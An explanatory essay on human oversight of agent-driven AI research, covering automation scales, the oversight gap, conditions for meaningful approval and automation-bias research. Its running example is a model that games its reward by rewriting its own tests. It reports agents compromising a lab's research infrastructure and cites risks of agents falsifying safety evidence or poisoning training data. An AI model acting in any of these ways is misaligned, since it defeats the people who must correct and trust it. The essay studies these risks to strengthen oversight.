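# Meaningful human involvement in automated AI research

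## What automated AI research is and where people come into it

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI agents carry out some or all of the steps, from writing code to interpreting results. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It edits files, runs programs, reads the output and picks its next action, sometimes for hours. Definitions differ slightly on which research counts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes only work that makes AI systems more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about oversight, since an agent that writes a faulty safety test can do as much harm as one that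 writes a faulty training recipe.

The practice is new. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rough chronology of its development at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. Agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, while people still supervise and approve the work.

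### One idea, six phases

Agents have taken over some parts of research more than others. The most detailed public list of these parts is in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. O*NET is a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI sorted more than sixty tasks at AI companies into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Its researchers drew the list from the literature and from brainstorming, and they call it a first attempt. Within three months, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used the list to classify the work of the company's own agents.

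For example, a researcher might notice that the laboratory's coding model stops too early on long tasks, and suspect that it would keep working if training rewarded partial progress.

*Decide* covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put computing power. An agent can propose ideas and rank them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. People still do most of this phase, though. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of task, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. The person's role is to choose, which includes rejecting ideas.

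In the *design* phase, the idea becomes a specification. For the coding model, this means defining the reward, the number that scores each attempt during training. Training shifts the model towards whatever scores well. The agent suggests one point for every software test that the model's code passes. A person who reads the specification can ask how else a model might earn those points, and this is a good time to ask because nobody has used any computing time yet.

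*Build* means writing code and assembling datasets. The agent writes the scoring program, collects practice tasks and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that colleagues can review before merging. If the scoring program reads its tests from a folder that the model in training can also write to, the model could get full marks by rewriting the tests. The mistake would be in two or three lines of a long pull request, where a reviewer could miss it.

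*Run* is the phase in which the training run happens. This long computation, often spread across many machines, adjusts the model's internal numbers. Epoch AI also includes maintaining hardware clusters and the company's live services in this phase. The agent watches the run, restarts it after a crash and perhaps changes a setting. A person can require a sign-off before any such change, or stop the run. According to Chan and colleagues, monitoring a large run takes rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and there is little data on how well AI systems do it. In the example, the reward climbs fast, which looks like a good sign.

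The agent then *analyses* the results by comparing the new model with the old one and drawing charts, and concludes that partial credit works. Someone who opened twenty of the model's attempts at random would probably find the rewritten tests, which can't be seen from the charts alone. Finally, the agent *communicates* its findings in a memo recommending the new reward for the next large model. A person reads the memo and agrees, and the cycle returns to deciding. Epoch AI points out that the memo could disappear, since AI systems may have other ways of passing findings to one another. That would be a loss for supervisors, because the memo may be the only thing in the cycle that a busy person reads from start to finish.

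So a person could approve the work at all six phases and still send the next stage a model that has learned to cheat.

### What "AI leads" means

Epoch AI also rated each task by how far current AI systems automate it, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for lookups or polishing text |
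| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

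Level 4 matters most for oversight because it is the last level at which a person has a definite job. It is defined as the AI "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The person no longer has to review everything, as they do at level 2, and the definition doesn't require them to understand what they approve. The researcher who skimmed the memo and agreed to it meets this definition just as well as one who spent a day reading the model's attempts.

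This is not a serious fault in a scale for measuring automation, and its makers describe the ratings as quite subjective anyway. Still, a laboratory that rates a task at level 4 has disclosed how much of it the agent did, but very little about the quality of the supervision.

### Three positions for a supervisor

"Supervises" can describe quite different working days. A person can approve each step, watch and intervene, or set goals and review results in bulk.

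Approving each step means that the agent stops before every action of a certain kind, such as running a command or launching a job, and waits for a person's approval. People often call this having a human in the loop. It prevents these actions from happening by default, but it slows the agent down, because the agent can go no faster than the person answers, and an agent that works for hours may produce hundreds of requests. The arrangement suits levels 2 and 3 of the scale, where the person is already following the work closely.

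A human "on the loop" watches the agent and intervenes only if something looks wrong, so this arrangement depends on the person noticing problems in time. There is some evidence that researchers do actively intervene. OpenAI found that, among successful agent tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. However, that figure comes from an AI classifier and covers only interventions that people made on successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how often someone should have intervened but didn't. Researchers' attention is also limited. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so researchers who did nothing but watch would each have had about three agents to follow.

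People delegate more when they set goals and review the results in bulk. The person writes an objective, leaves, and comes back to a batch of finished work, which they sample or read in summary. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop participant from a leading AI company who was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have created himself and probably more than he could read closely.

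Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. The users came from many occupations, so these findings apply only loosely to research at a laboratory. If they do hold there, the people best equipped to spot a mistake may see the fewest intermediate steps.

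One researcher can hold all three positions in an afternoon, approving one large training run individually, monitoring another, and accepting a week's minor code changes as a batch. The position also doesn't determine how good the supervision is, because carefully reviewing thirty items out of three hundred can catch more problems than quickly approving all of them.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

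Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Oversight therefore involves both understanding and control, and approval at level 4 guarantees only the control.

Three further terms go with the definition:

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs.
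- Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools.
- The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight actually achieved.

The gap is the demand for oversight minus the oversight achieved. It doesn't include capacity, because a company can have the people and tools for oversight and still forgo it, through negligence or to save money.

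In a hypothetical example, a team produces 40 pull requests a week and each takes half an hour to review properly, so the demand for review is 20 hours. The team could spare 16 hours but spends only 12, which leaves a gap of 8. Agents then triple the output to 120 pull requests, raising demand to 60 hours. The agents also save the team time, so its members can now spare 30 hours, and they spend all 30 on review. They spend two and a half times as long on review as before, but the gap has grown from 8 hours to 30. Hours are a crude measure of oversight, because a reviewer who cannot follow the code achieves little however long they spend. How much oversight a process needs is also partly a matter of judgement, since people weigh safety against cost and speed differently, so Chan and colleagues analyse changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

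They see reasons the gap could widen or narrow. Automation could narrow it by taking over routine work, which would free researchers to supervise. Agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor agents more continuously than employees would tolerate. Automation could also help develop AI oversight tools faster, and more capable systems might make fewer mistakes.

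On the other hand, agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour, and each of these may need review. Their results may be harder to understand and their errors harder to notice. Researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that lets them sense when something is wrong. Companies may employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to check the work and could leave dangerous decisions to a small group. And if progress speeds up, each decision matters more and there is less time to think about it.

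Chan and colleagues do not predict whether the narrowing or the widening effects will be larger, and propose measurements instead. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants were more pessimistic. They thought human oversight would likely decline as AI took on more of the research, because researchers already struggle to fully understand what AI systems produce and because competition pushes companies to move fast. This is expert opinion from July 2025, not a measurement, but the two lists of effects give it some support. Most of the narrowing effects depend on a company choosing to act, since the freed hours have to go into supervision and a person or a system has to read the logs. Several of the widening effects, such as the greater volume and the fading familiarity with the code, happen without anyone choosing them.

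### What the people are for

There are four main reasons to involve people in research when agents do the work and other software can check it. Some could hold even if others didn't.

People are there to catch errors, such as the scoring program with the editable tests, and misaligned behaviour, meaning an agent's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. Toner and colleagues report that some of the workshop participants worried that, with less human oversight, such an agent could use the research process for its own ends. A good enough AI reviewer could take over much of the work of catching errors. It could perhaps also catch some misaligned behaviour, but for that people would have to trust the reviewer as well.

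The other two reasons would apply even if detection were perfect. Somebody has to answer to colleagues, regulators and the public for a decision to train or release a model, and an agent can't be dismissed or sued. People also need to keep the power to slow the work down or stop it. OpenAI used that power in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service on which training depended, restored it with heavier restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August, however, restricting work on one model, Astra, barely reduced the overall volume of research. In the week after the company tightened security around Astra, the computing power allotted to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, but work on other models took up about 85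 per cent of what was freed.

In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) called for human consent to be a condition of this kind of research. The signatories of the resulting statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, which the leading laboratories now use agents to help create.

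The signatories named two safeguards, human approval and human assistance, and automation erodes the second. As agents do more of the work, people assist less, and the red line depends more on approval. The signatories asked for ways to make their red lines testable and wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that they had not crossed them. But the statement does not define approval. The researcher who read the memo and agreed to it gave explicit human approval to a model that had learned to rewrite its own tests. Whether a red line like this one protects anybody depends on what approval requires beyond a person saying yes.

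## Five conditions that separate real from nominal approval

A year after the Beijing statement, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) stated that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have long studied similar questions about weapons, medical software and automated decisions about individuals. Their accounts differ on several conditions but overlap enough to yield a test with five. An approval that lacks any one of the five is nominal.

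| Condition | What the approver needs | The researcher who approved the coding model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Access to the evidence that bears on the decision | Had a memo and charts, but not the model's attempts |
| Understanding | A grasp of how the work functions and how it could fail | Didn't know that the model could edit its own tests |
| Time | Enough to examine the work as closely as its risks require | Skimmed the memo |
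| Authority | Power to stop or change the work, which others respect | Could probably have refused |
| Discrimination | A tendency to reject faulty work more often than sound work | Unknown, because nobody had measured it |

### Information and understanding

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most general account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that to do this reliably a person needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to follow through), and intentions that fit the role.

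Epistemic access covers both the evidence that reaches a person and what the person makes of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which builds on this account, distinguishes between having the relevant cues, noticing them and interpreting them correctly. The researcher in the example might never have received the model's attempts, might have received them in a folder of ten thousand that nobody opened, or might have opened one, seen an edited test and taken it for routine tidying. These failures need different remedies, and more data would help only with the first. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes a repository that contains an answer as a resource to which people still need usable connections. Agents log almost everything they do, so a laboratory can easily supply information and still have nobody who understands the work.

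Who selects the information also matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop". Even an accurate memo from the agent that did the work doesn't meet that standard. The approver needs some evidence that the agent did not choose, such as twenty of its attempts drawn at random.

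There is less agreement on how much an approver must understand. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the amount open, because it varies with the context. A person may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. Clymer and colleagues are stricter. They want developers to understand thoroughly the "safety-critical details" of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, which they distinguish from just knowing the facts. They also say developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems, since a misaligned agent could falsify the evidence. The deadline they set for this is the point at which a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

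Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It consists of three capacities, and strength in one can't make up for the lack of another:

- Verification is the ability to look for contradictions and unsupported steps in an AI system's output, beyond checking that it sounds plausible. The researcher would hunt for attempts that earned full marks with code that didn't work.
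- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind the work. The researcher would explain, without asking the agent, how a passed test becomes a point and where the tests are stored.
- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when work should not proceed. The researcher would notice that nobody had tried the model on tests it couldn't reach, and would hold the recommendation back.

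Lin and colleagues want people to show these capacities without AI help, because the capacities matter most when that help is missing, late or wrong. They don't expect people to be able to do all the work by hand. A software developer can forget syntax, for example, but must still be able to reason about how the program might fail and which properties must always hold. Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, because working AI assistance hides the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring where the threshold lies. The three capacities are useful even if the decline is gradual.

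No standard can require people to explain what nobody in the field can explain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They expect researchers to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly and to be quite familiar with the findings, but not to know the root causes of a model's behaviour. They also let a team hold this understanding collectively, with some responsible person understanding each key aspect, whereas Sterz and colleagues write their conditions for an individual. The collective version suits research better, since few people could master every part of a large training run, but it allows the person who signs to be the one who understands least. That person should at least know which colleague can answer for each part, and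 should have heard from them before signing.

### Time

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one of several obstacles to oversight, along with exhaustion and badly designed jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes time a requirement, alongside usable evidence, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. There is a good reason to prefer this stricter treatment in automated research, because agents can use up a reviewer's time without changing anything else about the reviewer's position. The hypothetical team with 30 hours for 120 pull requests has the same expertise, access and right to say no as it had before the agents arrived, but it can give each request only fifteen minutes, half the time needed.

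Delay makes the shortage worse. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), fast generation produces more material with more connections between its parts, and limited time makes it harder to understand that material well enough to evaluate it carefully. Postponing the review can add to the difficulty, because sources, assumptions and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct. Half an hour of review on the day an agent finishes is probably more useful than half an hour a month later, when forty other changes depend on the agent's work.

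It is easy to tell when a reviewer spent too little time. Someone who approved 200 changes in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each, which is too short for a real review, however expert they are. A longer time doesn't show that the review was real, since a change can sit open on a screen for half an hour while the reviewer answers email.

### Authority

A person who can only watch a system can't reduce its risks. Sterz and colleagues also rule out what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or making decisions that the workplace ignores by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, like halting a production line. By that standard, a researcher who can cancel an expensive training run has authority, even if they would hate to use it.

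This may be too generous to employers. Sterz and colleagues themselves point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it if they expect trouble explaining their decision. Authority is easy to grant on paper, so it is worth asking whether anyone in the role has ever refused an important piece of work, and what happened to the work and to that person.

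European data protection law has a similar condition. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. That gives companies a reason to involve a person in name only. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 close this loophole by requiring meaningful involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines thus cover authority, understanding and information. They concern decisions about individuals, so they don't govern how a laboratory merges code, but they show that regulators had to deal with nominal approval well before agents did research.

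It also matters when a person can use their authority. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and serves to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid them. Chan and colleagues instead count informed control as part of oversight. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but the timing of a review affects what powers the reviewer needs. Signing off a change before anyone merges it is control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, while reading through last week's merged changes is oversight. Someone reviewing merged changes needs the power to undo them, which can be expensive. If a flawed reward has already shaped a model, the laboratory may have to retrain it.

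Manheim and Homewood also warn that some organisations include people in a process only for the sake of appearances, without designing it to take their judgement into account. They want a substantive argument that the arrangement works as constructed. In such an argument, an organisation could describe its reviewers' access, training, hours and powers but omit whether they catch anything, which matters most.

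### Discrimination: two reviewers with similar records

A reviewer can have all the other advantages and still approve bad work. The fault may be too subtle, or the reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and neglect evidence against it. So the test needs a condition about results. Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by its objective, and Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. Neither idea includes a number, but a simple example provides one.

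Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are sound. Reviewer A rejects 60 per cent of the harmful changes and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewer B rejects 5 per cent of each.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Sound changes rejected, out of 980 | 49 | 49 |
| All changes rejected | 61 | 50 |
| All changes approved | 939 | 950 |
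| Harmful changes approved | 8 | 19 |
| Harmful share of approved changes | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Both reviewers approve about 94 or 95 per cent of the changes they see, and both reject something most days. But A has cut the harmful share by more than half, while B has left it unchanged. Chance could hide the difference in their totals, since B would reject 61 or more changes in about one batch out of fifteen if its rejections are independent of one another.

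The general rule takes three quantities. Let *p* be the harmful share before review, *h* the share of harmful changes that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of sound changes that the reviewer rejects. The harmful share among approved changes is then:

*p*(1 − *h*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If *h* equals *f*, the expression reduces to *p*, however high the two rates are. If B became stricter and rejected half of everything, the team would lose 490 sound changes, and the 500 approved ones would still include 10 harmful ones, or 2 per cent. The quality of review therefore can't be judged from the rejection rate alone. Reading through the rejections for obvious mistakes isn't enough either, because 49 of A's 61 rejections are mistakes too. To tell the reviewers apart, somebody has to know which changes were harmful, which is the reason for planting known defects in the work.

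A reviewer discriminates to some degree whenever *h* is above *f*. Reviewer A does, but still approves eight harmful changes. That might be tolerable for an internal charting tool, but if a single bad change could corrupt the training of the next large model, the laboratory needs another safeguard to catch what A misses.

Real figures of this kind exist for a related activity, the peer review of research papers. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer and compared its verdicts with conference decisions. Their human figures came from a 2021 experiment on agreement between reviewers at a machine learning conference. The human reviewers rejected 83 per cent of the papers that deserved rejection by the experiment's standard, and 52 per cent of those that deserved acceptance. On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer rejected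 48 per cent and 17 per cent respectively. Both gaps are 31 percentage points, so the human and automated reviewers separated the papers about equally well, although the humans were far harsher. The standard was other people's decisions and the two sets of papers differed, so the figures measure agreement more than the detection of errors. They still show that rejection rates can mislead, because anyone who treated harshness as a sign of care would have thought the human reviewers much better.

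### What an approval-by-approval test leaves out

Two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, self-control and fitting intentions, have no separate place among the five. A tired reviewer lacks self-control. A reviewer may lack fitting intentions without malice, because their roles conflict, as with a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. A researcher who approves results from their own agents as a deadline approaches is in much the same position. The five conditions reveal this weakness only through poor discrimination, after the reviewer has already missed problems. They might never reveal it in a reviewer who behaves well only when expecting a test. Laboratories therefore have to consider motives when they choose reviewers, and can't rely on the statistics alone.

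The other omission concerns the process as a whole. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control over autonomous systems, with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. It requires both "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing means that its actions lead back to at least one designer or operator who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

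The coding model satisfies neither tracking nor tracing. Its training responded to the number of passed tests, but the researchers' reason for the reward was to get working code, and nobody on the team understood what the scoring program allowed. These two requirements don't always agree with the five conditions, though. A system could satisfy tracking and tracing without anyone approving its individual actions, so the philosophers' account is more permissive towards a supervisor who sets goals and then leaves. But it is stricter about cumulative effects. If a hundred small changes each received real, careful and well-informed approval and together took the research somewhere nobody chose, tracking would still fail.

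### Whether anyone can do the job

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight. He concluded that people are often unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Sterz and colleagues discuss this criticism at length and concede much of the evidence. People accept wrong outputs and also override right ones, and training and displays of the system's confidence help inconsistently. Organisations also often adopt AI to improve on human judgement, then put the same humans in charge of checking it. In a laboratory, a sign-off rule could make a reckless process look responsible and so help it continue.

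The evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and designs that make the human's task easier. In one design, the software produces a set of candidate answers that has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software selects it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This restriction improved accuracy on certain tasks, but those were tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, which research rarely offers.

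Green's criticism succeeds against any rule that requires only a person's presence. It has less force against the five conditions, because he wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do it, and discrimination requires that evidence. But an organisation that adopts the test must stop describing the work as overseen if its reviewers turn out to resemble B. According to Lin and colleagues, it can instead redesign how people and AI work together, change the human role (for example by adding a second review), or move the responsibility to people able to carry it.

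The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a related worry, that a human can become a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. This protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. An approver given fifteen minutes and a polished memo could easily end up in this position.

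The reply is to make responsibility depend on the conditions. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Lin and colleagues hold that accountability should depend on the ability to verify and intervene, so that when a role makes this impossible, responsibility passes to whoever designed the role. On this view, the manager who set the quota is responsible for the fifteen-minute approval. Bodkin and colleagues would also give the whole team the duty to understand, and would respond to failures by changing the organisation's work instead of punishing individuals.

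A record of a reviewer's circumstances protects the reviewer only if the employer is honest. A company can record that a reviewer had time and access when they had neither, and the record then becomes evidence against the reviewer. A reviewer's authority should therefore include the right to withhold judgement by saying "I can't assess this", without having to either approve the work or find a fault in it.

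### The case for judging outcomes alone

The opposite objection is that if AI can do research and check it, human inspection may only slow it down. Tim Rocktäschel co-founded Recursive, a start-up that is trying to build self-improving AI. He borrows the idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up, from the writer Stanisław Lem, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*, Recursive describes AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments, validates the results and uses them to choose the next experiment. The Tokyo company Sakana AI, where several of Lu's co-authors work, likewise wants to leave behind "human-bound limits", according to its *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*. This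 reasoning can easily lead to the view that only outcomes matter, and that it is irrelevant whether a person read the code if the new model is measurably better and safer.

Neither Recursive nor Lu and colleagues quite takes that step in public. Bodkin and colleagues describe Lu's programme as an effort to fully automate AI research without human inspection, but they add that both groups acknowledge safety as an open research problem. People also took part in Lu's experiment. The system, The AI Scientist, came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote complete papers. The team submitted three to a conference workshop in 2025, and one received an average score of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. Nobody edited the papers, but team members filtered the output at every stage and selected the final three partly by checking that the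 code correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues say, correctly, that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, among others and at a higher total cost, but somebody would then have had to find them. Incorrect implementations were among the system's common failures. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and paper quality rose with newer models, so such failures have probably become rarer since.

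Judging work by its outcomes works well where someone can measure the outcome easily and independently. If an agent rewrites a program to make it faster, the team can time the new version and compare its outputs with those of the old one, and reading every line may add little. Safety research is harder to judge this way because the same agents often produce the measurement. The coding model scored very well on the measure its developers were using. Clymer and colleagues describe worse possibilities, in which misaligned agents falsify safety experiments, plant dangerous goals in training data, or fail to report harmful behaviour by other AI systems. The measured outcome could still look good in any of these cases. Bodkin and colleagues add that flaws that reach a trained model are hard to fix and may escape detection, so a laboratory that waits for bad outcomes may learn of them late or never.

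The objection is partly right, because discrimination is judged by outcomes and the two-reviewer calculation is the same whether B is a person or a program. If an automated reviewer reliably caught more harmful changes than people did, using people as the main detectors would make research less safe. People's role would then be to answer for decisions and to stop the work when necessary, rather than to find errors.

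The remaining dispute is largely about the burden of proof. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until developers present a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run without that oversight. Clymer and colleagues set a similar bar for letting AI systems assess safety evidence. An advocate of full automation could accept both demands in principle and try to meet them. Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers have sketched such a case for the techniques meant to contain untrustworthy agents, but that nobody has yet demonstrated one.

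## What automation bias research shows about rubber-stamping

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before coding agents existed. In a typical experiment, participants do a task with an automated aid. They know the aid can be wrong, and they have another way to check it. The experimenter makes the aid fail at chosen moments, and so can directly measure how well participants tell its faulty answers from its correct ones.

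The research distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem that the automation didn't flag. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The researcher who approved the coding model's reward made an omission error if the agent's memo didn't mention where the tests were stored and the researcher didn't think to ask. It would have been a commission error if they had opened one of the model's attempts, seen a rewritten test and adopted the reward anyway because the memo recommended it.

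### Losing the skill to supervise

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who automate most of a process usually leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing what happens, and they retain little of what they are taught about it in a classroom. They also keep a mental picture of the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, and someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those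 skills.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

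This argument relied on other people's studies, and for a long time there was little direct evidence from expert work, but there is now some from medicine. Medical Economics describes a loss of skill among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. In the best-known study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so other things may have changed at the same time, but the drop appeared within months and among experienced specialists.

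Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### In the flight simulator

In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Over the eight flights, 100 events required a button press. Half the students had an aid that flagged events and showed them what to press. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges never did.

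Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94.

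The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. For most purposes, that would make the arrangement a success. But an employer who looked only at the totals would miss the harm, which occurred entirely on the few events that the human was there to catch.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights that included automation failures. Every pilot who received a false automated engine-fire warning shut the engine down, though the pilots said in interviews that they wouldn't do so on such a warning alone.

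### Whether training and expertise protect

In another experiment, Skitka tested several safeguards on 144 students, 96 in two-person crews and 48 working alone. Skitka told some students that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. Some also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

Adding a second person and showing an on-screen prompt made no difference, and the order to verify didn't help significantly. Only teaching people about the bias worked. It reduced commission errors by about a third, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This is plausible, because a warned person can check a wrong instruction but has nothing to check when the instruction is missing.

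In a 2010 review of the field, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey connected automation bias with complacency, in which people detect failures less well under automation than under manual control. They explained both largely through attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Practice doesn't eliminate complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's one-third reduction suggests that they can still reduce it.

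People may learn more from experiencing an aid's failures than from hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had some engineering students experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training, while others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid more thoroughly, but still incompletely, and some still followed wrong diagnoses. People also monitor an aid more carefully when its reliability varies than when it stays constant, so they may become complacent about an agent that has worked well for weeks.

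### Radiologists and doctors

Medical studies offer a better comparison with research, because the participants are experts and the tasks require judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

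*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
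|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

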